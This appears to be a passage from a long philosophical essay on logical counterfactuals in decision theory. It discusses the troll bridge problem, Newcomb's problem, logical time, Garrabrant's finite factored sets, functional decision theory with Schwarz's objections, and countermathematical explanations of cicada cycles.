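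The agent takes one box and finds $10, as the second hypothesis predicted. But on the first hypothesis, the agent now knows the box was full, so taking both would have paid $11. No experience can refute this, because the agent didn't take both. A trader who bet that taking both would have paid $1 probably loses the money, whereas a conditional bet would have returned it. An agent can therefore satisfy the basic constraint and perhaps go on believing forever that it should take both boxes.

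Demski rejects such permissiveness, partly because of an argument that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets it would accept that together guarantee a loss. So Demski wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in situations that actually arise, but to be able to differ in merely supposed ones, such as the supposition that crossing has been proved to be bad. Demski had not yet constructed a theory with both features. One suggestion was a kind of conditional bet that proofs don't affect, so that proving "if A, then B" would not make B certain given A. In the replies, Demski granted that this "sounds like a huge hack".

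### A troll for the new beliefs

The most serious objection in the replies is that the troll can use a different condition. The agent's beliefs about what would happen must come from some system of reasoning, X, and the troll could destroy the bridge if X is inconsistent, rather than if Peano arithmetic is. If X lets the agent draw ordinary logical conclusions and reason about its own code, then the argument about Peano arithmetic also applies to X. To avoid this, X must lack some step that Peano arithmetic allows. The reader who raised this objection asked why, in that case, the agent shouldn't just use the weaker logic for everything.

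Demski replied that X is meant to be extremely weak, since beliefs about logically impossible acts may have to violate logic. But Demski called the concern serious and conceded that a system could fall into the same trap if it came to rely on something like Peano arithmetic or started with the wrong beliefs. Demski wrote that the aim was to make the definition of a rational agent "broad enough that crossing is permissible."

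That is a modest aim. The reader pointed out that an agent could also start out convinced that crossing yields −10, in which case it would never cross and never learn otherwise. An agent that starts out convinced of the opposite does better, but only because somebody gave it the right answer in advance. Demski hopes that agents would learn the right answer by trying an act whenever their two kinds of expectation disagree about it, as long as they don't fear a disaster. This may work for bridges, but it wouldn't help with an act that the agent is right never to try.

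Demski and Garrabrant had already expressed a similar doubt. They write that calling counterfactuals subjective "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents do something in the real world when they make decisions, and a theory should describe what they do.

### The agent's view and the observer's

One reader of *Troll Bridge* suggested that the agent uses counterfactuals that are right for an outside observer but wrong for the agent itself. On this view, an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its reasoning is inconsistent and expect the bridge to collapse. The agent, while deciding, should consider only the effects of crossing.

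This is very close to the distinction that Menzies and Price drew with agent probabilities. *Troll Bridge* compares the problem to the case of the gene that causes both smoking and cancer. In both cases, an action that is a sign of a bad outcome looks like its cause. An inconsistent logic would make the agent cross and make the troll destroy the bridge, just as the gene makes people smoke and gives them cancer.

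But Price and Weslake's reply about smoking doesn't apply to the bridge case. They say people know things about their own case that make the statistics a poor guide, whereas the agent at the bridge has a proof about itself, and the observer can have the same proof. If agent probabilities are ordinary conditional probabilities that respect proofs, they count against crossing too.

Demski's counterfactual beliefs could replace agent probabilities here, because an agent can hold them without treating its act as evidence about its logic. But they don't require the agent to reason this way. According to Price, people hold the past fixed while they choose because they deliberate before they act. The agent at the bridge needs a similar reason to hold the consistency of arithmetic fixed while it varies its own act. Order in time can't provide one, because the act and the consistency of arithmetic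 are both mathematical facts, and neither comes before the other. Without such a reason, the agent's beliefs are equally coherent whether or not it holds arithmetic fixed.

### More time to think

More computing removes most logical uncertainty. As the days pass, the price of any given sentence about the output of a program that halts goes to $0 or $1. A faster reasoner gets there sooner, so which questions are open depends on who is reasoning, as Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, has argued. Uncertainty about a coin toss is different because no amount of thinking removes it.

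Extra thought also harms the agent in the troll bridge problem, since an agent that hasn't found the argument crosses and gets the reward. One reader proposed that a sensible agent would stop thinking before finding the argument. Demski answered that the agent would need a way to know when to stop. The argument is short, so the agent would have to stop early, but beliefs formed early are unreliable. Forgetting a dangerous thought is no better, since the agent may reach the same conclusion again, or may have to remember something to avoid it.

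Another reader doubted that the argument applies to limited agents, because such an agent might not have found the proof by the time it decides. Demski agreed that a limited search is not guaranteed to find the proof, but expected a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to make the argument work under further assumptions.

A logical inductor expects its later beliefs to be better than its present ones. Its current price for a sentence approaches the price it expects to set later, so it doesn't expect more thought to mislead it in any particular direction. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport study when agents preserve their own properties over time. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for earlier work on agents that had to prove their acts meet some standard. It isn't the same obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities, and the paper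 sketches some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected payout. But an agent that can trust its later reasoning in general is still vulnerable to the troll, whose argument also works against agents that use probabilities.

One kind of uncertainty remains even with faster computing. If a sentence is true exactly when a logical inductor's price for it today is below 50%, getting better at such sentences only brings the inductor's price closer to 50%. The inductor can settle the sentence tomorrow, and another reasoner might settle it today, just as a bystander can predict Ismael's box. An agent can make its own acts uncertain in this way by exploring whenever it becomes too sure of its next act, but exploring sometimes means taking the bill it thinks is worse.

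## What could take the place of time's direction

People can hold the past fixed while they choose, because they deliberate before they act. The agent at the bridge could not treat arithmetic the same way, because logic has no before and after. If a program returns 10 exactly when some equation has a solution, neither fact comes first. An agent-perspective account of logical counterfactuals needs something else to give the program's reasoning a direction, and it must determine which facts the program keeps when it supposes a different output.

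### The order of computation

A running program has an obvious order, because it computes some values from others. The world program in the five-and-ten problem runs the agent and then uses the agent's output to set the payout. So one could keep every value computed without the agent's output and recompute the rest. If we suppose that the agent returns 5, we rerun only the last step and get a payout of $5, which is correct.

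This order is a property of the particular program, though, not of the facts it computes. One program can multiply 8 by 9 to get 72, and another can divide 72 by 8 to get 9. If the 8 had been a 6, the first program would keep the 9 and get 54, while the second would keep the 72 and get 12. The equation 8 × 9 = 72 gives no reason to prefer either answer.

Some functions seem to have a direction of their own, because they are much harder to compute one way than the other. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is quick, but finding those factors from 8,633 takes longer, and for products with many hundreds of digits, no published method is fast enough on an ordinary computer. One-way functions have this property in a strong form, since a fast program can compute them, but no fast program can find an input that produces a given output, except in a negligible share of cases.

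One-way functions resemble records in that one side is easy to learn about from the other, but the easy direction is reversed. A footprint comes after the walk and makes it easy to find out about the walk, while the walk's later consequences are hard to foresee. With a one-way function, the later item, the output, is easy to work out from the earlier one. The product 8,633 fully determines its two prime factors, but they are hard to work out from it.

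One-way functions are also a poor model of means and ends. An agent that wants a particular output has to find an input that produces it, and a one-way function makes that hard. An agent with only two options can instead compute the result of each, but it still has to know what to hold fixed when it does, and the difficulty of inverting the function doesn't determine that. In multiplication, for example, anybody who has the product and one factor can find the other factor by division. So when we vary one factor, holding the product fixed is about as easy as holding the other factor fixed.

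Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, either. They can exist only if P differs from NP, which means, roughly, that for some problems we can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly. This was still unproven on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. The theorist Scott Aaronson had just written that a proof felt close.

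Earlier that week, Anthropic's model Claude and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, less than four hours apart. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) explains the result through two formulas, the determinant and the permanent, that differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the proofs show that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in general. Whether P equals NP is still open, and even a proof that they differ would show only that some cases of a problem are hard, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to invert in nearly all cases.

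Particular candidates can also fail. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. The companies point out that the weaknesses have always existed. If such a weakness makes a function easy to invert, the function never had the direction people thought it had, whereas no algorithm could undermine the thermodynamic gradient in this way.

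### Logical time

If the order in which machines run their programs took the place of time's direction, the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. A predictor that runs the agent's code finishes before the agent starts, so the prediction would be held fixed. This conclusion is doubtful because both runs compute the answer to the same mathematical question.

Demski discusses a different ordering, logical time, which applies to the facts themselves. Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out the rest of the game in their head, sees that they would lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. The player's actual move depends on how the imagined game goes, so it comes later in logical time than the imagined game, even though nobody plays that game.

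Predicting something means trying to be later than it in logical time, so two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later. But being earlier can be an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses, so a driver does well if the other can foresee that they won't swerve. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* makes the related point that in many games where each player hands the decision to a program that can read the other programs' code, the flow of information matters more than the order of events on the clock.

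The fact that a program takes one box has a single place in logical time, however many machines run the program. So the prediction in Newcomb's problem isn't logically earlier than the act, even if the predictor made it last week. If the agent holds fixed only what is logically earlier, the prediction varies with its act. The agent then expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so it takes one.

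Logical time also lets an agent treat a single game as part of a series. The agent can often work out what happens in a simpler version of the game, such as one between the same players with less time to think, and count that version as an earlier round. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, it could then play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and afterwards copying the other player's previous move. Two agents who reason like this can cooperate even though they meet only once.

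We still need a way to tell which facts are earlier. Demski treats logical time as an informal aid to intuition and says it adds nothing formal to an account of which logical facts depend on which. If so, such an account can't rest on logical time. In the chess example, we knew that the imagined game was earlier because we already knew that the player's move depended on it.

One could define the order independently by listing theorems by the length of their shortest proofs. A statement's logical time would be its place in the list. But that place depends on the choice of axioms, since adding a theorem as an axiom gives it a one-line proof. And if there were a short proof of what the agent will do, the act would come early in the list, perhaps before the facts that the agent is supposed to weigh in choosing it.

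### The agent that simulates its predictor

Logical time is harder to apply when the agent has more computing power than the predictor, because the agent can then simulate the predictor and find out what is in the box before choosing. Gary Drescher and Slepnev described versions of this problem. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* works through two cases in which the agent and the predictor both reason by proof.

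One of them uses Peano arithmetic and can search through proofs of any length, which would require something like Slepnev's oracle. The other searches only up to a fixed length but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. Like the agent at the bridge, the agent in both cases searches for the highest payout first, which here is $1,001,000.

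In the first case, the agent uses set theory. The predictor fills the opaque box if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will take one box. The agent's search is limited, so Peano arithmetic can prove what the agent does by tracing its run step by step. Set theory can prove this, and also that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, so the agent can prove that the prediction will match its act, and therefore that taking one box pays $1,000,000. It can't prove that either act pays $1,001,000, because it would act on that proof and make the proof's conclusion false. So it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

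In the second case, the agent and the predictor swap systems. The predictor's search is now limited, so the agent can work through it step by step in Peano arithmetic and prove whether the box is full. If it is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and takes both. If it is empty, the best payout the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it again takes both. The predictor can prove with a short argument in set theory that the agent takes both boxes either way, so it leaves the box empty.

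| | Predictor's system | Agent's system | Agent takes | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Peano arithmetic, any length | Set theory, limited length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Second case | Set theory, limited length | Peano arithmetic, any length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the second case, it is hard to say whether the agent or the predictor is later in logical time, because each is later in one respect. The agent can search further, so for it the prediction is an early fact that it can look up. The predictor has stronger axioms, so it can draw conclusions about the agent's endless search without going through it. The agent can't see that the prediction depends on its own act, because its axioms are too weak to show that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. From outside, we can see this dependence, and we can see that an agent would do better if it acted as though it controlled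 the prediction.

One commenter suggested that the agent may be right to take both boxes, since it doesn't know whether the predictor's system is consistent. But the commenter worried that the agent proves "if I take one box, I get nothing" just by showing that the box is empty, and has no proof that taking one box would pay the million.

The analogy with physical time fails in this case. On Ismael's account, a person can safely hold a past event fixed if it has left a trace. The agent that simulates its predictor has something better than a trace, since it can prove what the prediction was. But the predictor made its prediction by working out what the agent would do with such a proof. So holding fixed whatever one has already settled works well for facts about the past but leaves the agent worse off here. The agent might do better by not looking at the prediction, but it would then have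 to know in advance which facts to leave unsettled, and it can't learn that from their place in logical time.

Demski notes that logical induction brings the two ways of being later closer together, because a logical inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. But logical induction doesn't get rid of the loops, because two agents that use it can each predict the other well by looking at how similar agents behave in similar situations. These early predictions always have some chance of being wrong, since only running the computation would rule out error, but a predictor that is right 99 times in 100 is enough for Newcomb's problem.

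### Two bits and their exclusive-or

Garrabrant has looked for an order in probabilities instead. Pearl's earlier method for inferring causal order from statistics starts from a given list of variables, and it has trouble when some of them are fixed functions of others, as logical facts very often are. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts with only a finite set of possible worlds and treats every way of sorting them into groups as a variable.

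A factorisation is a set of variables, called factors, such that choosing one value for each factor always picks out exactly one world. Each factor must have at least two values. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also contains further factors.

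Suppose X and Y are independent bits, each 1 with probability 0.3. Z is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 otherwise.

| X | Y | Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

X and Y form a factorisation, because their values together determine a single row. Under this factorisation, the history of X is X alone and the history of Z contains both X and Y, so X is strictly before Z. But Y and Z also determine a single row, since X is the exclusive-or of Y and Z. If we use them as the factors, the history of Z is Z alone and the history of X contains both Y and Z, so Z is strictly before X. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either factorisation.

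The probabilities rule out the factorisation that puts Z before X, because factors have to be independent. X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.09, which is 0.3 × 0.3, as independence requires. Z is 1 with probability 0.42, so if Y and Z were independent, they would both be 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.42, or 0.126. The table gives 0.21, so Y and Z can't both be factors.

Garrabrant proves that X comes before Z even if we allow hidden factors that don't appear in the table. The proof assumes that the independence of X and Y is no coincidence, which means that their histories share no factors. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history must be in the history of Y or of Z. None of them is in Y's history, so all of them are in Z's. By the same argument, Z's history also contains all of Y's. Since Y can vary, its history has at least one factor, which X's history lacks.

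Garrabrant also reads "before" as describing which concepts are more basic, so it need not refer to time. In an example adapted from Goodman, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. We could call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Its colour and its number each come before whether it is bleen, just as X and Y come before Z.

Of the three substitutes for time, a factorisation shows most clearly what to hold fixed. To suppose that a factor had a different value, we change that factor, keep the others, and work out the rest. Starting from the top row, if X had been 1, Y would still have been 0, and Z would have been 1. If we suppose instead that Z had been 1, there is no single answer, because either X or Y might have been different. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if its value fixes every factor in its history, which is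 true of X but not of Z. A variable that isn't counterfactable can still be good enough for a particular purpose, if what we care about comes out the same whichever of its factors we change.

A program's output is more like Z than like X, because we work it out from the code and many different programs return 5. This doesn't matter in the five-and-ten problem, where the payout depends only on the output, so any program that returns 5 gets $5. It would matter if the payout also depended on how the program was written. Either way, if we use a set of worlds that contains different programs, we are no longer asking what would follow if this program returned 5. Leong's method of forgetting replaced the question in the same way.

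Garrabrant also suggests a way to resolve some loops. An agent consults a forecast of its decision's effects before deciding, so the effects can seem to come both before and after the decision. If we treat the forecast as a less detailed version of the effects, the forecast can come before the decision and the full effects after it. This helps less with a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, because its forecast includes every detail of the act that matters.

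### Whose probabilities?

For coins and other physical things, we can estimate the probabilities from how often each outcome occurs. For logical facts, it is less clear where the probabilities should come from. Let X now be 1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is 0, 1 or 2, let Y be 1 if the next digit is 0, 1 or 2, and let Z again be their exclusive-or. A reasoner who knows all of mathematics gives one row of the table probability 1 and the others 0. By the test we used above, any two of the variables are then independent, because 1 × 1 is 1 and anything times 0 is 0. So the test can't rule out either factorisation.

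The order appears only for a reasoner who hasn't worked out the digits. If a logical inductor has no quick way to predict them, it might assign probabilities of about 30% to X, 30% to Y and 42% to Z, and treat X and Y as independent. The table is then the same as before, and X comes before Z. The order disappears once the inductor has computed the two digits. A program that makes an easy choice may lose the order before it finishes computing its output.

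We could get the probabilities from frequencies here too, by looking at many pairs of neighbouring digits. The resulting order wouldn't depend on how much anyone had computed, but it would depend on which facts we count as similar to the one in question. For the output of one program in an unusual decision problem, there may be no natural class of similar facts.

A technical problem also arises if X and Y are 1 when the digits are odd, so that each is 1 with a probability of about 50%. All four rows then have probability 0.25, and any two of X, Y and Z are independent. If none of this independence is a coincidence, the history of X must be contained in the combined histories of Y and Z but share nothing with either. No variable that can take two values has such a history. Garrabrant calls this a major obstacle and expects such cases to come up many times in logical induction.

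One of the first uses that Garrabrant and colleagues considered for logical induction was inferring what depends on what in logic. Pearl's method was unsuitable because so many of the variables were functions of one another. Garrabrant thinks factored sets come much closer to being suitable, but describes them as "still far from ready" for this purpose.

### Entropy in reversible machines

Programs run on physical machines, which have a thermodynamic gradient, so perhaps a program could get its direction from that gradient. In *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (2024), Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter show how a causal order can arise in a simple world with deterministic and reversible laws. Each system in their model has a visible state and an endless row of hidden dice. At every event, one system's row shifts by one place to bring up a new die, and a reversible rule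 combines this die with the visible states of the systems involved. The dice start out fair and independent of one another and of everything visible. This starting condition plays the role of the Past Hypothesis.

In their example, one system is a walker that moves up one, moves down one or stays put, each with probability 1/3. It then copies its position into a second system that serves as a memory, and takes another random step. If we know where the walker starts, the entropy of its position rises from 0 to about 1.58 bits after the first step and 2.20 bits after the second.

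Played backward, the same history looks like a series of miracles. The walker goes straight to the number stored in the memory without any contact with it, and then returns to exactly where it started. When the history runs forward, each event uses a fresh die, so its probabilities depend only on what happens at that event. But when it runs backward, the dice values are correlated with the walker's position, so we can't work out the probabilities for one event without knowing about the others.

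The forward probabilities form a causal network of the kind Pearl uses, with arrows that lead away from the starting time. If something outside a system changes it at one event, the effects spread along the arrows and leave everything earlier unchanged. Ebtekar and Hutter use this causal structure to derive both the rise of entropy and the fact that a memory can keep records of the past but not of the future. This reverses the more usual order of explanation, which starts from thermodynamics, as Ismael does. One of their reasons is that the causal structure prevents two separate systems from becoming correlated for no reason, while rising entropy alone would allow it as long as the entropy of each rose enough.

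Ebtekar (2021) earlier proved a similar result for a reversible cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same local rule. According to *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023), the starting condition doesn't have to be perfectly tidy, since any sufficiently smooth distribution of the hidden details eventually leads to the same behaviour. So far, the proofs cover only models of this type, not realistic physics.

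Ebtekar and Hutter also explain why such a world might contain deliberators. Natural selection could favour an algorithm that models each available act as an outside intervention, estimates the results and carries out the act with the best one. The algorithm is deterministic, and the acts it rejects never happen. It closely resembles the program with the two bills. However, selection may favour other algorithms where Newcomb-like predictors are common.

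If results like these extend to real physics, they apply to a running computer. Its visible states are the contents of its memory, and the hidden details are the exact motions of its particles. If a stray particle flips a bit halfway through a calculation, later contents of the memory may change, but earlier ones don't. Computers also usually erase information as they run, and by Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases a small minimum amount of heat.

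Unlike the computer that calculates it, the exclusive-or function has no events, hidden details or starting condition. It is just the four rows of the table without the probabilities. We can give it an entropy by assigning probabilities to its inputs, but this entropy falls from input to output instead of rising. If X and Y are each 1 with probability 0.3, their joint entropy is about 1.76 bits, while that of Z is about 0.98. For a function that never gives the same output for two inputs, the entropy doesn't change. When a computer replaces X and Y with Z, the entropy of its surroundings rises to make up for the missing 0.78 bits, but a function has no surroundings whose entropy could rise.

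Gyenis (2026) argues in *The Causal Second Law* that if a science meets certain conditions, its causal regularities have an entropy of their own, which can't decrease from a robust cause to its effect. Gyenis distinguishes this from the way entropy changes over time. But we have to know the causal regularities before we can define this entropy, so we can't use it to decide which of two logical facts to treat as the cause.

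The physical direction of the machine also gives a program the wrong counterfactual in Newcomb's problem. If something flips the output on the agent's own machine, a prediction that another computer made an hour ago doesn't change. An agent that gets its direction from physics treats a different output as a malfunction of its own machine, so it will take both boxes.

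## Intervening on the output of a computation

An agent can suppose that its own machine gave a different output, or that the computation itself had a different output on every machine that runs it. Functional decision theory uses the second approach, with a method taken from the study of causation.

### Cutting a variable from its causes

Pearl's model of a causal system has two parts, a set of probabilities for some variables and a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. An intervention on a variable X, written do(X = x), deletes the arrows into X, sets X to x, and recomputes only the variables downstream of X. The drug in Price's doughnut story intervenes on the craving in this way. Neither this procedure nor Woodward's definition of an intervention requires an agent to choose the value of X.

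Causal decision theory can use this operation to evaluate acts. In Newcomb's problem, the agent intervenes on its physical act, and the prediction stays fixed because the act doesn't affect it.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) apply the same operation to a new node in the graph, which represents the output of the agent's decision function. This mathematical function turns the agent's beliefs, goals and observations into a choice. One arrow leads from the node to the act. Another leads to the prediction, because a good predictor works out what the same function will return. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link subjunctive dependence. Intervening on the new node changes both the act and the prediction, so the theory recommends taking one box.

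Evidential theory also recommends one box, but the two theories differ on other cases. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a homeowner who hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and may then send her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be excellent evidence that the house is free of termites, so evidential theory recommends paying.

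A functional agent refuses, because no arrow leads from her decision function to the termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. If her function returns "pay", she loses $1,000,000 in one case in ten and $1,000 in the other nine, or $100,900 on average. If it returns "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 in one case in ten and nothing in the other nine, or $100,000 on average.

### Two copies of one program

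The difference between causal and functional decision theory is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. The copies run on separate machines with the same input, and each returns "cooperate" or "defect". The table gives the payoff to the first copy.

| | Second copy cooperates | Second copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| First copy cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First copy defects | 5 | 1 |

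Suppose the first copy intervenes only on its own act. The second copy's act then stays fixed, and the first copy assigns some probability q to the second copy cooperating. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1.

If the first copy instead intervenes on the program's output, both acts change together. The output "cooperate" gives each copy 3 and "defect" gives each copy 1, so the program cooperates.

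The causal calculation uses all four cells of the table, but in two of them the same computation gives two different answers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking what would happen if a working calculator adding 6,288 and 1,048 displayed 3,159 while the sum remained 7,336.

The machines don't have to be perfectly reliable for cooperating to be better. If the second machine malfunctions one time in ten and returns the opposite answer, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4. Cooperating remains better as long as the machine works properly more than five times in seven.

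### Where the arrows come from

It is obvious how to draw the graph for two copies, but in general somebody has to supply it. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any logical sentence, true or false, and works out how things would be if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so they require the agent to start with a graph of what depends on what. Pearl has methods for finding causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for logical arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

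In the five-and-ten problem, the graph needs a single arrow from the output to the payout, with the rule that the payout equals the output. A program that has this graph will value both bills correctly. But the rule already specifies what the program would get from either bill, as Lewis's dependency hypothesis did. A game theorist quoted in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggests that the theory's real contribution may be a way to write down problems that contain good predictors. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked.) On this view, decision theorists already had good decision rules but didn't know how to write down such problems. Intervening on outputs gives them a way to do so, and they can then solve the problems with their usual methods.

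An experimenter can test a causal arrow by intervening, for example by giving people a drug and seeing what changes. But no experimenter can change a program's output while its code and input stay the same and the machine works properly. We can change the input or edit the code and see which other programs' outputs change, but neither test changes the output of the original computation.

We also have to decide whether the graph includes the steps inside a computation. Suppose our program gives "cooperate" and "defect" a score each and returns the option with the higher score. The other player runs the same scoring step and picks the higher score with its own code, so the two programs always agree. Suppose both cooperate. If the graph includes the scores, an intervention on our output leaves them unchanged, so the other player still cooperates and defecting earns us 5. If the graph leaves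 the scores out and treats the two programs as one function, the intervention makes both players defect, and we earn 1. Functional decision theorists want the second answer, but Pearl's operation gives either one, depending on which graph we start with.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, that is, if only finitely many pairs of primes differed by two, although this may well be impossible. But these mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, so they are considering what Ismael calls a hypothetical, something that may yet turn out to be so. A program that has worked out its own output can't consider the other output in this way.

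They also point out that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and at judging how those predictions depend on what they do. This is better evidence, because people can do it even when they are sure of their own choice. It suggests that a usable method exists but doesn't identify it.

### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and published his main objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One is that we have no good model of supposing something impossible. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions, and conclude that there is no largest prime. If a functional agent reasoned like this about an output that its function doesn't give, it could conclude anything, including both that the opaque box would be empty and that it would contain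 a million dollars.

A defender can reply that the graph prevents this. The agent changes only the variables that the arrows lead to, rather than accepting everything that follows logically from the new output.

Schwarz also argues that the agent's beliefs under such a supposition would violate the laws of probability. The agent would presumably still be certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that its function does not return the supposed output. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory is also covered by a theorem of James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected payoff from simpler conditions on preferences. But the theorem assumes that beliefs under a supposition obey the laws of probability.

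The agent can stay coherent if its graph is small enough. For the two copies, the graph can consist of the output, the two acts and the payoff. If we set the output to "defect", both copies defect and get 1, without contradiction. A contradiction appears only if we add the program's code and the rules of arithmetic. So the agent avoids incoherence by leaving out the facts that determine its output, much as Leong's agent forgets them, but then the graph can't show what else depends on those facts.

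Another of Schwarz's objections concerns whether supposing a different output in one problem should also change the agent's output in other problems. Suppose a functional agent would in fact return one act in one problem and a different act in a second. If supposing a different output in the first problem also changes its output in the second, the agent may choose an act in the first because of the advantages of a different act in the second.

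Changing the output can also change what other people do. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Suppose he values a life without children at 100, a life with children at 40, and never existing at 0, and there is a 90% chance that his father used the same function. If the function returned "no children", he would exist only if his father had not used it, so this output is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, while "children" is worth 40. Under functional decision theory, he should therefore have children, even though he already exists and could have the life worth 100.

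The theory similarly implies that a blackmail victim who could escape ruin by paying $1 should refuse, because a reliable blackmailer would probably not have blackmailed someone whose function returned "refuse". Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of advice, arguing that agents who refuse to pay are rarely blackmailed and so do better on average. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success, since victims who pay do better than those who refuse. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a recent defence of functional decision theory, argues that the theory's verdicts are correct and that critics hold it to a standard they would apply to no other theory. But it leaves the objection about logical counterfactuals for others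 to answer.

Schwarz also asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible, when it could suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given option, since such agents are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, that the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. They object that the predictor would still be predicting the original function, so the agent would have to imagine the original function behaving like the new one, which is again impossible. This objection works only if the agent supposes that it swaps functions after the prediction. The agent could instead suppose that it had the other function all along, but that means changing its source code, not just its output.

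### Cicadas and the number thirteen

Philosophers of mathematics have tried, for a different purpose, to build the kind of model Schwarz finds missing. According to a popular theory, one fact explains another if the second would not have held without the first. For example, Suzy's throwing a rock explains why a bottle broke, because the bottle would not have broken if she had not thrown it. If mathematical facts can explain things too, applying the theory to them requires counterfactuals in which mathematics is different.

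Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, use the example of North American cicadas, some of which emerge every 13 years. They assume that the cicadas face predators that also appear in cycles. A cicada with a 14-year cycle can coincide repeatedly with predators that appear every 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, but one with a 13-year cycle can do so only with predators that appear every 1 or 13 years. So the fact that 13 is prime seems to help explain the cicadas' cycle.

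To test this, Baron and colleagues suppose that 13 also has the factors 2 and 6. They introduce a new operation, multiplication\*, which works like multiplication except that 2 times\* 6 is 13. They keep the match between numbers and years fixed, so a 13-year cicada would also coincide with predators that appear every 2 or 6 years, and 13 would no longer be such a good length for its cycle.

Baron and colleagues know that this kind of reasoning can go wrong. One might argue that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 12 would be 13, because 5 + 7 is 12. Subtracting 12 from both sides would make 0 equal to 1, and then all numbers would be equal. They reply that this argument holds too much fixed. It is like arguing that if John had worn his blue jacket instead of his green one, blue would be green, because the jacket he wore was green. They advise holding as much of mathematics fixed as possible without getting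 a contradiction.

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that the cicada example itself leads to a contradiction:

1. By the new rule, 2 times\* 6 is 13.
2. As before, 6 is 2 times\* 3. So 2 times\* 2 times\* 3 is 13.
3. As before, 3 times\* 4 is 12, and 4 is 2 times\* 2. So 2 times\* 2 times\* 3 is also 12.

This argument assumes that we can reorder and regroup the factors, as in ordinary multiplication. Without that assumption, multiplication\* can give 13 for one grouping and 12 for the other without contradiction. But then it breaks one of the most basic laws of arithmetic, and it no longer satisfies the theorem that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. Baron and colleagues say that multiplication\* would preserve the theorems of multiplication apart from whatever has to change along with the factors of 13. Kasirzadeh objects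 that they don't say which theorems those are.

In a 2020 paper, Baron and colleagues added that we should hold fixed the facts "upstream" of the one we change and let the facts "downstream" vary. They apply this to the theorem that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers above zero is divisible by 6. One reason it is true is that at least one of the three numbers is even. If none of 503, 504 and 505 were even, their product would be odd, and so not divisible by 6. Kasirzadeh replies that 504 is 252 × 2, and that this fact is plausibly upstream. If we hold it fixed and 504 isn't even, then 2 isn't even either. The advice also assumes that mathematical facts come in an order of dependence, and a program trying to evaluate its options doesn't have that order.

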